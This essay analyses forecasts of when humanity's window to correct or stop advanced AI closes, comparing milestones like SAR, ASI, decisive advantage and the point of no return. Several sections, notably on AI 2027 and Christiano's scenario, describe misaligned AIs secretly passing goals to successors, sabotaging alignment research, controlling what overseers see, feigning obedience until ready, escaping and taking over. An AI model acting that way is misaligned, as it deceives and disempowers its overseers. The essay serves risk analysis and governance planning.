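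Tadepalli also doubts what staff say about their own speedups. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. The calculation treats a speedup of 7 as worth 7 squared, or 49, times as many people, so 2 percent of the staff with AI would match the whole staff without it. When OpenAI put a similar choice to its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. By the same calculation, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3. This figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 itself contributed, and Tadepalli expects the true speedup to be somewhat higher.

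Google DeepMind's latest models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic on public benchmarks, although Tadepalli had assumed that its internal models were weaker. This is another reason to doubt that better internal models are the main source of speed, because if they were, DeepMind should have fallen further behind.

Mowshowitz accepts more of METR's findings and still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 under 50 percent, "but not so far under". Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. When progress accelerates, small changes in the rate can move a date a long way. The disagreement about when SAR will arrive is modest. Mowshowitz agrees with the AI Futures Project that SAR would quickly lead to TED-AI. For anyone who believes this, choosing between the two milestones changes the window by only a few months.

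### Would SAR lead quickly to TED-AI?

The forecast for TED-AI depends on that belief, which METR's data can't support. Tadepalli points out that METR studied AI's contribution to AI research and gathered no evidence about whether automated research would produce AI that excels at everything else. Someone who already expected progress to stall between SAR and TED-AI has no reason to change their mind because of METR's report.

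Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. The second claim depends partly on how much research labor each gain in AI capability adds. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident about that, because research labor at Anthropic seems to have grown far more than he would have expected from the rise in capability.

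The findings changed Davidson's mind less about whether adding labor keeps speeding up research. Anthropic's speedup is evidence against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps, but a shortage of computing power could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers couldn't find them without more hardware. Davidson thinks the evidence "could still go either way" and is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. If there is such a cap, SAR could arrive soon and ASI much later, so the window would be much longer if it closes at ASI than at SAR.

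A more specific version of this doubt comes from a model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, which adapts the AI Futures Project's November forecast. It divides AI research into three stages:

1. Researchers run many small experiments and pick the best result.
2. They repeat it at full scale, where only part of the gain survives. That part is called transfer.
3. The full-scale gain shows up on some measurable score, and only part of it reflects what people want from the AI. That part is called validity.

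As an invented example, suppose a small experiment gives a 10 percent improvement. If half of that survives at full scale and 40 percent of what survives is of real value, the useful gain is 2 percent. An AI that made transfer perfect would raise the useful gain to 4 percent, but raising it further would require better validity, meaning that a larger share of the improvement is of real value.

AI can practice improving transfer because a company finds out fairly quickly whether a result held up at full scale. Validity is harder to train because people have to try the product in the real world, and an AI may learn to raise the score without making the product better. Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin cites, argues that in most fields outside coding, the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy.

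The AI Futures Project assumes that AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In its model, the top researchers are about 3 standard deviations above the median, so AI would go from median to top in roughly one such year. For validity, ronbodkin assumes half a standard deviation a year, so the same improvement would take about six years. It takes less calendar time when the rest of the research speeds up.

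If validity improves at the slower rate of half a standard deviation a year, the model predicts TED-AI in February 2029, little more than two years away. If validity improves at 3 standard deviations a year, as other skills do, the model predicts June 2027, close to the July 2027 median that ronbodkin attributes to the AI Futures Project. The slower rate for this one skill therefore adds 20 months to a window that closes at TED-AI. But the slower rate is a guess, and the model holds the growth of computing power fixed.

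### Which parts of research is AI good at?

Two recent benchmarks bear on that guess. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested the part of research taste that is easier to check. On each of eight AI research problems, a model designed experiments, a separate AI that stayed the same throughout wrote the code, and the model used the results to design the next experiments. Sherburn measured how much computing power each of 20 models needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less than the top attempt by human experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

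The gain in efficiency has been doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. That looks like the fast improvement that the AI Futures Project assumes. But Sherburn's scores for the quality of the final results kept doubling about every 14.6 months. AI has become much quicker at reaching good results on these problems, without a matching jump in their quality.

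*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a judgment that nobody can check against a right answer. It compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers, keeping only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly and tended to agree. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 percent of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model was a little over a third of the way from guessing to human performance.

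These results fit ronbodkin's division between skills that are easy and hard to train. They are weaker evidence about the rate, because *TASTE* is a single measurement from August 2026 with only 92 pairs. *TASTE* also treats human preferences as the correct answers, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them.

### What would tell the views apart

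Repeating the *TASTE* test on each new model would help most in judging ronbodkin's objection. If scores stayed near 60 percent through 2027 while efficiency on *TasteVal* kept doubling every few months, that would be a good reason to expect a long gap between SAR and TED-AI. If scores reached the human level within a few model releases, the objection would be much weaker. The test can't measure much above the human level.

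To settle Tadepalli's objection, companies would have to disclose how fast their experiment compute is growing. If it is growing well above the old trend, AI accounts for less of the recent acceleration, and SAR forecasts based on that acceleration are too early. Growth on trend would support METR's conclusion. The February 2027 forecast will be tested first, because by the end of that spring either a SAR will exist or this method's median will have been too early.

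A company could also apply Cotra's definition on a small scale by giving one research area to AI agents for a few months, with no human help, and comparing the results with those of a similar area where people and AI work together. That would detect automation before any company had to fire its staff, though a few months might be too short to reveal poor long-term choices.

None of these tests would show whether people could still correct a SAR that had already built its successor. Before they reach SAR, companies could study this by deliberately giving a model an unwanted goal, letting it help train a second model, and checking whether reviewers who don't know the goal can find it in the second model. If the reviewers usually failed, governments would have a strong reason to treat SAR as their deadline. Success would be more ambiguous, because a SAR might hide its goals far better than the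 weaker model in the trial.

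## Closing the window at decisive advantage or loss of control

Some writers on AI risk think that no level of AI ability closes the window by itself, since people might be able to switch off a superintelligence but not some weaker system. On this view, the window closes when power shifts so that people can no longer correct AI or one group can overrule everyone else.

If a government gains a decisive strategic advantage and stays in control of its AI, its own leaders can still change course, but nobody else can make them. If people lose control of AI altogether, the window closes for those leaders too.

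### From a research lead to domination

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a "level of technological and other advantages" that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so it might have the advantage for years without using it. Readers have argued over whether the United States had one just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. It had only a few, and the Soviet Union had just recovered from enormous wartime losses.

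The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage depends on the holder's situation. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than threatening destruction, since the holder might have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

A lead in AI research becomes a decisive advantage only if several things happen:

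1. The leader's better AI speeds up its research, so the gap in ability grows.
2. Rivals fail to close the gap by copying, theft or sabotage.
3. The leader turns its AI into weapons, hacking ability, wealth or political influence.
4. These overcome every rival's defenses, including nuclear weapons.
5. The leader stays in control of its AI throughout.

A leader's advantage in ability can grow even if its lead in time doesn't. Suppose a rival follows the same path two months behind. At a progress multiplier of 2, those two months are worth four months of ordinary progress. At 25, the value Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), they are worth about four years, and at 250, about 42 years.

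In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland suggests other ways a small lead could grow. A company with much better AI gets more value from each chip, so it might be able to buy chips from its competitors. It could also use its AI to lobby the government to protect its position. Lifland calls this an intuition that might be wrong.

Others are more confident that AI will bring a decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects some of their statements, including a RAND author's view that a leader might at some point hold or even extend its lead indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

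### Rivals, thieves and nuclear weapons

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition between the United States and China, doubts that a lead would become large enough to be decisive. If AI advances through numbered levels of capability, the leader might need to be at level 30 to have power over rivals at level 15. People who favor a race seem to imagine instead that some level gives its holder power over anyone one level below.

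A lead that large may be hard to get. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so catching up takes fewer resources than moving ahead, and followers can train their models on the leader's outputs. Military strength also depends heavily on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. According to the paper, however, better algorithms may escape these diminishing returns, so leads could grow quickly.

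Theft would shrink the gap further. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level security scale on which only level 5 can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally at level 2 or 3, and no quick fix would get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A state that stole a model would still need the chips and skill to run and improve it, so it might come close to the leader without catching up.

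Theft makes a decisive advantage less likely, but it may make loss of control more likely, because the original developer could no longer end the danger by shutting down its model.

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to world domination. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report worries that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defense nearly perfect. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

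*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the up-front cost of acting. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 10 percent chance of working, the prize must be worth at least 910 to justify it. If the chance is 90 percent, a prize of about 12 is enough. AI could therefore undermine deterrence by making a successful strike likely, even if not certain.

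The paper concludes that an AI race has no equivalent of retaliation, because whoever first builds an AGI that serves its interests dominates everyone else completely. But its model assumes this domination, and critics dispute the assumption. A country that leads in AI does not yet dominate the world if a rival still has working nuclear missiles.

The slow pace of military construction limits both sides. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of a new class of American missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. In a takeoff of a year or two, a country could not rebuild a deterrent that AI had made vulnerable, and its rival would have little time to build a missile shield. An attack on the computers that control the weapons would not require such construction, so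 it may be the likelier way for deterrence to fail quickly.

A country that expected to lose might act before the leader's advantage became decisive. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that states in a race will consider sabotaging data centers or even bombing them. Such an attack could keep the window open by stopping the leader, or it could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

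Keeping control of the AI may be the hardest requirement for the leader to meet. A fast intelligence explosion is the most likely way to build a decisive lead, but according to *Against racing to AGI* it also raises the risk that no human group stays in control. In a short takeoff, loss of control is therefore at least as plausible an end to the window as one country's victory.

### Do breakthroughs wait on experiments?

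Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, disputes a different step, from better AI to new physical technology. Luuk argues that for a catastrophe to occur soon after superintelligence arrives, the AI would need to have the necessary knowledge already or acquire it within weeks, gain control of something dangerous just as fast, and then misuse it. For new physical technology, Luuk expects the learning to take months or years, because physical experiments take time however clever the researcher is.

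Luuk tests this in a simulation where intelligence, β, sets how often an agent picks the best available experiment. The rest of the time it picks at random and succeeds with probability r, the share of experiments worth running. Each experiment therefore succeeds with probability

β + (1 − β)r

If 10 percent of experiments are worth running (r = 0.1), an agent with β of 0.9 succeeds 91 percent of the time and one with β of 0.1 succeeds 19 percent, so the smarter agent is 4.8 times as fast. Even if almost no experiments are worth running, it can't be more than 9 times as fast (0.9 divided by 0.1). When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

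The ceiling depends on the β chosen for ordinary researchers. If they picked the best experiment only 1 percent of the time, the ceiling would be 90 instead of 9. The agent also runs one experiment per step, while an AI with access to a country's laboratories could run thousands at once. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out discoveries that come from combining earlier results.

Even if Luuk is right, people have less time than the argument may suggest. Luuk counts months to years as slow, but many of the forecast windows are that short. An AI might also gain power without any new physical technology, by hacking or persuading people. Luuk accepts that experiments impose no such delay in purely digital fields, but the simulation suggests that approval requirements could slow an AI there. Requiring outside authorization for some steps cut the smarter agent's advantage over an ordinary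 one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because waiting for approval took up most of the time it would have saved. Governments could use such requirements to keep the window open longer.

### The point of no return

In 2020 Kokotajlo argued that the date of an AI takeover is the wrong one to plan around. People choosing careers or projects need to know when it will be too late to change the outcome, and that could happen well before AIs are in charge. He defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and gave three examples:

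1. A company has a superhuman AI that it still keeps confined. Nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon build and release their own. There isn't time to convince them of the danger. The AIs may need years to conquer the world, but nobody can stop them.
2. Weak, specialized AIs have spread through the economy and begun a slow takeoff. Capabilities are improving much faster than safety methods. The AIs earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep them out of positions of power.
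3. AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously.

The confined AI example shows that the point of no return can come before any takeover and before anyone has a decisive advantage. That AI may have done nothing visibly wrong. The spread of weak AIs and the collapse of public debate could happen years before superintelligence. The persuasion example doesn't require a misaligned AI, because people could do the damage with obedient tools.

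The confined AI is the most convincing of these examples, because it depends simply on whether persuading other developers takes longer than it takes them to build their own AI. The others depend on continued political opposition, which can weaken after an accident. Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. But Kokotajlo's definition applies once people have lost enough influence that they can no longer make a significant difference, even if they still have some. He also allowed that this loss might take several years and might already have begun.

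### Losing influence little by little

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of fading influence in detail. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Wages have made up about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent, so companies mostly produce what people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom can refuse orders.

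If AI does this work better and more cheaply, each institution has less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. This can happen without any AI rebelling or even disobeying, because companies and governments adopt AI to avoid falling behind.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another could backfire. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes. People might also not notice that they were losing influence, because they could be growing richer at the same time.

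The process has no obvious date when the window closes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as having no single defining event. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. They leave open whether any of these has a tipping point.

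If people lose control gradually, the window closes at different times for different measures. Suppose a legislature could pass a tax on AI companies within a year if it started today. In ten years, when those companies supply most of the government's revenue, passing the same law might take five years, and later it might be impossible. Ambitious measures would become impossible before modest ones.

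People who believe in a gradual loss of control can still estimate when it would happen. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who estimates a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. Critch puts most of that chance between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If regulation or a chip shortage interrupted that progress, people would have more time to notice the drift and reverse it. The scenarios also assume that people keep handing over decisions as their influence falls, though voters might resist once they lose their jobs.

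### Why a misaligned AI might stay and wait

In many older stories, a misaligned AI escapes from its developer as soon as it can. In AI 2027, the misaligned AI stays inside the company, helps with the research and secretly gives its successor goals that serve the older AI. Lifland explains why in the AXRP interview.

The leading companies control most of the world's advanced chips. An AI that escaped couldn't take over many of the rest unnoticed, so the AIs still inside the companies would soon overtake it. The more widely it spread, the more likely people would be to detect it and unite against it. If it stayed, its company would gradually hand it strategic decisions because it was better at them, and within months it might be making nearly all of them. Government officials would do the same, since those who didn't use it would fall behind those who did.

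Lifland gives some exceptions. An AI that couldn't pass its goals to its successor would have much more reason to escape, since the next model would replace it. A misaligned AI might also have more reason to escape if competitors had built aligned AIs that could expose it, though those AIs could help hunt it down afterward.

In the story, the point of no return comes in late 2027, but the AI waits until 2030 to take over openly. Life seems fine for most of the time in between. Lifland explains that the AI has little to lose by waiting, because it is confident people won't take back control, and it wants to be very sure it can survive without them. Robots spend those years building factories that make more robots. Lifland adds that the team didn't feel strongly about the exact length of the wait.

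This story is a serious problem for anyone who plans to respond to visible misbehavior, because the AI would show none for two years. However, people in the story do get evidence of misalignment earlier, while they can still act on it. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, someone leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of officials and managers votes on whether to slow down.

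### How long would AI need people?

An AI that needed people to run its power plants would have to keep enough people alive and working to do so. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when that need would end. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep running and growing after every person had died, which would require it to mine raw materials, make chips, generate power and repair its own machines.

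Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of it happening within twenty years. His median estimate is about fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so smarter AI would make them useful. Lee thinks that robot hands are much worse than human ones, and that robots wear out too quickly to be economical. Six years ago Lee wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the exact settings that one machine in a chip factory needs. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training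 AI on such tasks, and that a very capable AI could learn them by trial and error.

Cotra thinks millions of robots could sustain a reasonably large AI population, while Lee has 100 million or a billion in mind. This gap accounts for only a few years of the difference between their timelines. If factories make 10,000 useful robots this year and double production every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years, 100 million during the fourteenth year and a billion during the seventeenth. Much of the remaining difference comes from Lee's doubt that today's robots are good enough to count as the start of that doubling.

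Neither Lee nor Cotra thinks AI would have to be self-sufficient to run a society. Lee imagines people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do, and thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could replace them. Lee thinks the AI would need tens of millions of people, but hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, but thinks thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI needs. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI could get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

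### Putting the closing events in order

Mowshowitz's six meanings of "time until" range from an AI gaining some ability to everyone dying, but the events in between have no fixed order. AI could take over research before the point of no return, and anyone who closes the window at SAR thinks the two happen at nearly the same time. In the persuasion example, humans are still doing all the research when they pass the point of no return. The gap between the point of no return and a visible takeover could be weeks or many years.

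The table below lists five possible closing events in the order of the AI 2027 story, with the main reason to doubt each one's place.

| Closing event | Why its place in the order is in dispute |
|---|---|
| A company trusts a misaligned AI with its research | The company might still catch the AI and withdraw its trust, so this need not close the window |
| Point of no return | Politics or a race between developers could bring it about before any company trusts such an AI |
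| Decisive strategic advantage | Close rivals or nuclear weapons could prevent it, and gradual loss of control doesn't require it |
| AI that can survive without people | It could come decades after a takeover if AIs can direct human workers |
| Visible takeover | It might come before AI is self-sufficient, or people might never recognize one |

The biggest disagreement is over whether the point of no return comes before a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo's examples suggest that it can, because people can run out of time or fail to agree while they are still collectively stronger than any AI. The two would coincide if people kept their chance to stop an AI until it was strong enough to defeat everyone. The point at which an AI becomes self-sufficient matters less to the window's length. An AI would need to be self-sufficient to survive killing everyone, but people could have lost control long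 before then.

### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave the most prominent recent forecast of a takeover. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview published on November 16 (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that AI had gone from posing a hypothetical risk to posing a severe one within the next 6 to 12 months. When asked, he confirmed that he meant AIs taking over or disempowering humanity.

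He gave estimates for three events. The last appears in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes more of the conversation.

| Event | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AIs take over or disempower humanity | Closer to 10 percent than 1 percent within a year | Significantly more than 10 percent if developers go at full speed |
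| Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | Nobody slows development |
| AI that could overthrow the government | Plausibly 3, 6 or 12 months away | None stated |

All three run from the date of the interview, not from an AI milestone. "Within a year" therefore means by mid-November 2027, and his 6 to 12 months aren't directly comparable to the thirteen months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence in the 2025 forecast. An AI able to overthrow the government wouldn't necessarily try. Christiano gave no date for the point of no return, but he thought it quite likely that people would lose control at some stage of a rapid intelligence explosion. On his account, the window could close before the takeover whose date he was estimating.

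In Christiano's scenario, as Häggström (2026) summarizes it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a group of AI agents inside a company takes effective control of it, then copies itself out. Billions of copies take over the systems that run on the internet and overthrow the government. Unlike the AIs in AI 2027, these leave the company, but only after taking control of it. In both accounts, the event to watch for is the AIs gaining control of the developer.

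Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. He thinks the security work would take at least months and possibly 6 to 12 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), which may be as long as the window itself. If companies kept advancing at full speed in the meantime, the work might finish after a takeover had become possible. Pausing first lengthens the window, which gives companies more time to finish the work.

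The forecast is one expert's judgment, and Christiano admits that few people share his view that companies should pause now. He cites METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. These results are strong evidence of reasoning ability, but a takeover would also depend on how well AI could act outside a data center. Mowshowitz is somewhat more cautious, and thinks it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the full point of no return in 2027.

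### Dating a point that nobody can see

The main objection to closing the window at the point of no return is that people could identify that point only in hindsight, and perhaps not even then, since they would have to know what would have happened if they had acted differently. Without a closing date, forecasters can't calculate the window's length. Mowshowitz concedes that people will probably lose the ability to change course gradually rather than all at once, but still finds it useful to speak of a point.

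Observable events can set an earliest and a latest date for the window's closing. A successful intervention shows that the window was still open that day, and a failed one shows that it has probably closed for that kind of intervention. Suppose the window opens in January 2028. In March, a government orders a company to shut down its best AI, and inspectors confirm that no copies remain. In October 2029, the government gives a similar order, but the AI keeps running elsewhere. The window for shutting down AI then lasted at least two months and probably at most 21.

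The earlier limit is weaker if the AI is biding its time. An AI like the one in Lifland's story might obey every order that did little harm to its goals. Obedience to a shutdown order is therefore better evidence of control if the AI has strong reason to resist, for example because the order also deletes its successor, and if people can check the result without relying on AI. Even then, the test would show only that people could control the AI on that day, and a fast takeoff could make the result out of date within weeks.

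The later limit may come too late to be useful. If the AI doesn't openly refuse an order until it is ready to take over, the two limits could be years apart, as they are in AI 2027. A government planning its response mainly needs the earlier limit. It can treat the window as closing soon after the last convincing test, and test more often as research speeds up.

People can also set a deadline without knowing the exact moment of no return, by choosing an event they must act before and subtracting the time their measure needs. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. But Jurkovic thinks that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment during the intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months of November 2026.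 That puts the deadline between May and November 2027, at least a month or two before the median date. The deadline is only as reliable as the forecast behind it, but people can act on it while there is still time.

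## One forecast measured with different milestones

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, dates nearly every event to the month, so it is a good case for measuring how much the choice of events changes a window. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. An invented Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind.

The story splits into two endings in October 2027. The later dates here come from the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

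| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to US national security officials |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder (SC) |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a smaller version of Agent-3 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it |
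| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence (ASI), and probably the last month in which people could keep control |
| Mid-2028 | Officials nearly always accept Agent-5's advice, and the system for monitoring it no longer works |
| Mid-2030 | AI takes over openly and kills almost everyone |

The forecast's list of milestones puts the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August, but the chapter that introduces Agent-4 as the SAR is headed September. If September is right, every window that closes at SAR is a month longer.

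### Thirty windows from one story

Five of these events could open the window and six could close it, which makes thirty possible windows. The table lists their lengths in months, with early 2026 taken as February and the middle of a year as June.

| Opening event | SAR | Committee vote | SIAR | ASI | AIs in practical control (mid-2028) | Open takeover (mid-2030) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold speedup | 18 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 28 | 52 |
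| Officials see Agent-2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 16 | 40 |
| SC | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 15 | 39 |
| AGI announcement | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 35 |
| Leak to the press | −2 | under 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 |

The windows range from minus two months to more than four years. Moving the close from SAR to ASI always adds four months, which matters more when the window opens late. It lengthens a window that opens in early 2026 by about a fifth and nearly doubles one that opens at SC. A window that opens at the leak lasts two months if it closes at ASI, but if it closes at SAR, it closes two months before it opens.

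The window from the leak to SAR is negative because AI can already do all of OpenBrain's research when the public first hears about Agent-4. People can still respond after the leak, and in the story Congress subpoenas OpenBrain's executives, European leaders demand a pause, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. But the leak comes too late to prompt a measure that has to be finished before SAR. A six-month measure would have to start in February 2027, a month before SC exists, to finish by August. People would have to start it based on a forecast or an earlier event, such as the 1.5-fold speedup.

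The public's window could instead open in July, when OpenBrain announces AGI, leaving one month before SAR. People in the story then agree that something big is happening but disagree about what it is, and OpenBrain keeps the full Agent-3 to itself.

### The vote as a closing event

The window could also close at the committee's vote, where the two endings split. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and people stay in control. If that is realistic, the window in this story was still open two months after SAR.

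The writers have doubts about that ending. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later AI Futures Project scenario, has Agent-4 behave differently because they thought an AI so capable and so misaligned might not "go down without a fight". If it fought and won, the window would have closed before the committee met. Lifland told AXRP that even in the slowdown ending, people couldn't be very confident of success. The team also tried to write an ending that would still go well if slowing down for two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but struggled to make one realistic.

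People in the racing ending still make important decisions after the vote. In November the American president turns down a Chinese offer of a pause treaty. In December Agent-5 holds back from an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. But by then Agent-5 controls what the committee sees and makes sure no evidence appears that would cause the committee to stop. The vote is therefore a good event to mark the window's close if intervention relies on the committee's judgment, but December is better if someone only has to be physically able to act.

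The dates for practical control and open takeover are too late to be useful as the end of the intervention window. The writers think people probably have no plausible chance of keeping control after December 2027, so the window should exclude 30 of the 39 months between SC and the open takeover.

### Small changes of definition

If the window opens when AI makes progress "1.5 times as fast", its opening date in this forecast depends on whether that means algorithmic or overall progress. The AI Futures Project means algorithmic progress, which it counts as about half of normal progress, so overall progress is then only 1.25 times as fast. Overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast when algorithms improve twice as fast, and OpenBrain reaches this speed by January 2027 at the latest. The window from that point to ASI could be as short as 11 months instead of 22.

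Milestones that the writers didn't use fall on still other dates. In June 2027, removing all of OpenBrain's human researchers would slow its research by half. Removing the AI would slow it by 90 percent, since AI is making algorithms improve ten times as fast. That meets Cotra's definition of parity two months before SAR, but not her definition of full automation, which requires that removing the humans slow research by less than 25 percent.

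The writers also thought AI could plausibly go from nearly matching a research engineer to surpassing everyone at everything up to about five times faster or slower than they described. The nine months from SC to ASI would become almost four years at a fifth of the speed, or less than two months at five times the speed.

But people wouldn't necessarily speed up or slow down with the AI. Suppose a whistleblower needs two months after SAR to get the story out, however fast AI progresses. At the original pace, ASI comes four months after SAR, so the public has two months left before ASI. If AI progress runs at 75 percent of that pace, which was the forecasters' estimate for the real world in August 2026, the public has a little over three months. If it runs five times faster, ASI arrives less than a month after SAR and the public learns about Agent-4 more than a month after that, so its window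 is negative.

### Why two median dates don't give a median window

The length of each window above is one date subtracted from another, which works because a story has one date for each event. But in a forecast, subtracting one median date from another can produce a large error.

On AXRP, Lifland gave median dates of 2032 for an automated coder (AC), 2035 for a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and 2036 for ASI. The median dates for AC and TED-AI are three years apart, but Lifland's median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. For AC and ASI, the dates are four years apart and the median time was two years. Lifland explained that this mismatch happens when someone adds two quantities that both have long tails.

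As an invented example, suppose takeoff starts in 2, 5 or 10 years, with equal probability, and independently lasts 0.5, 1 or 6 years, also with equal probability. The table gives the number of years until takeoff ends in each of the nine equally likely futures.

| | Lasts 0.5 years | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in 2 years | 2.5 | 3 | 8 |
| Starts in 5 years | 5.5 | 6 | 11 |
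| Starts in 10 years | 10.5 | 11 | 16 |

The median start is 5 years away. The ends, from earliest to latest, are 2.5, 3, 5.5, 6, 8, 10.5, 11, 11 and 16 years away, so the median end is 8. The medians are three years apart, but the median window length is one year.

The difference arises because slow takeoffs push many of the end dates back by years, and fast ones can't pull the others forward by as much, since a takeoff's length can't fall below zero.

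A government that made the mistake of subtracting the medians would think it had three years. It might start a two-year measure when takeoff began, expecting a year to spare, but it would finish in time in only a third of the futures.

Averages don't have this problem. In the same example, the average start is about 5.7 years away, the average end is about 8.2 and the average length is 2.5, which is exactly the difference. But an average can be far from typical, and here two of the three possible takeoffs last a year or less. A few extreme answers can also distort it. When the survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* asked by what year there would be a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, the median answer was 2040 and the average was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and some very late answers pulled the average four decades past the median. The average also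 left out everyone who answered "never".

The error shrinks if early takeoffs tend to be fast. Suppose a takeoff that starts in 2 years lasts 0.5 years, one that starts in 5 years lasts 1 year, and one that starts in 10 years lasts 6 years. The ends are then 2.5, 6 and 16 years away, and the median end is one year after the median start, which matches the median length. Earlier takeoffs also tend to be faster in the AI Futures Model's simulations, but Lifland's figures show that a large error can remain. This link also makes the overall median length the wrong number for a government facing an early takeoff. In this example, that government would have only half a year, and it would need a forecast based only on the futures in which takeoff starts early.

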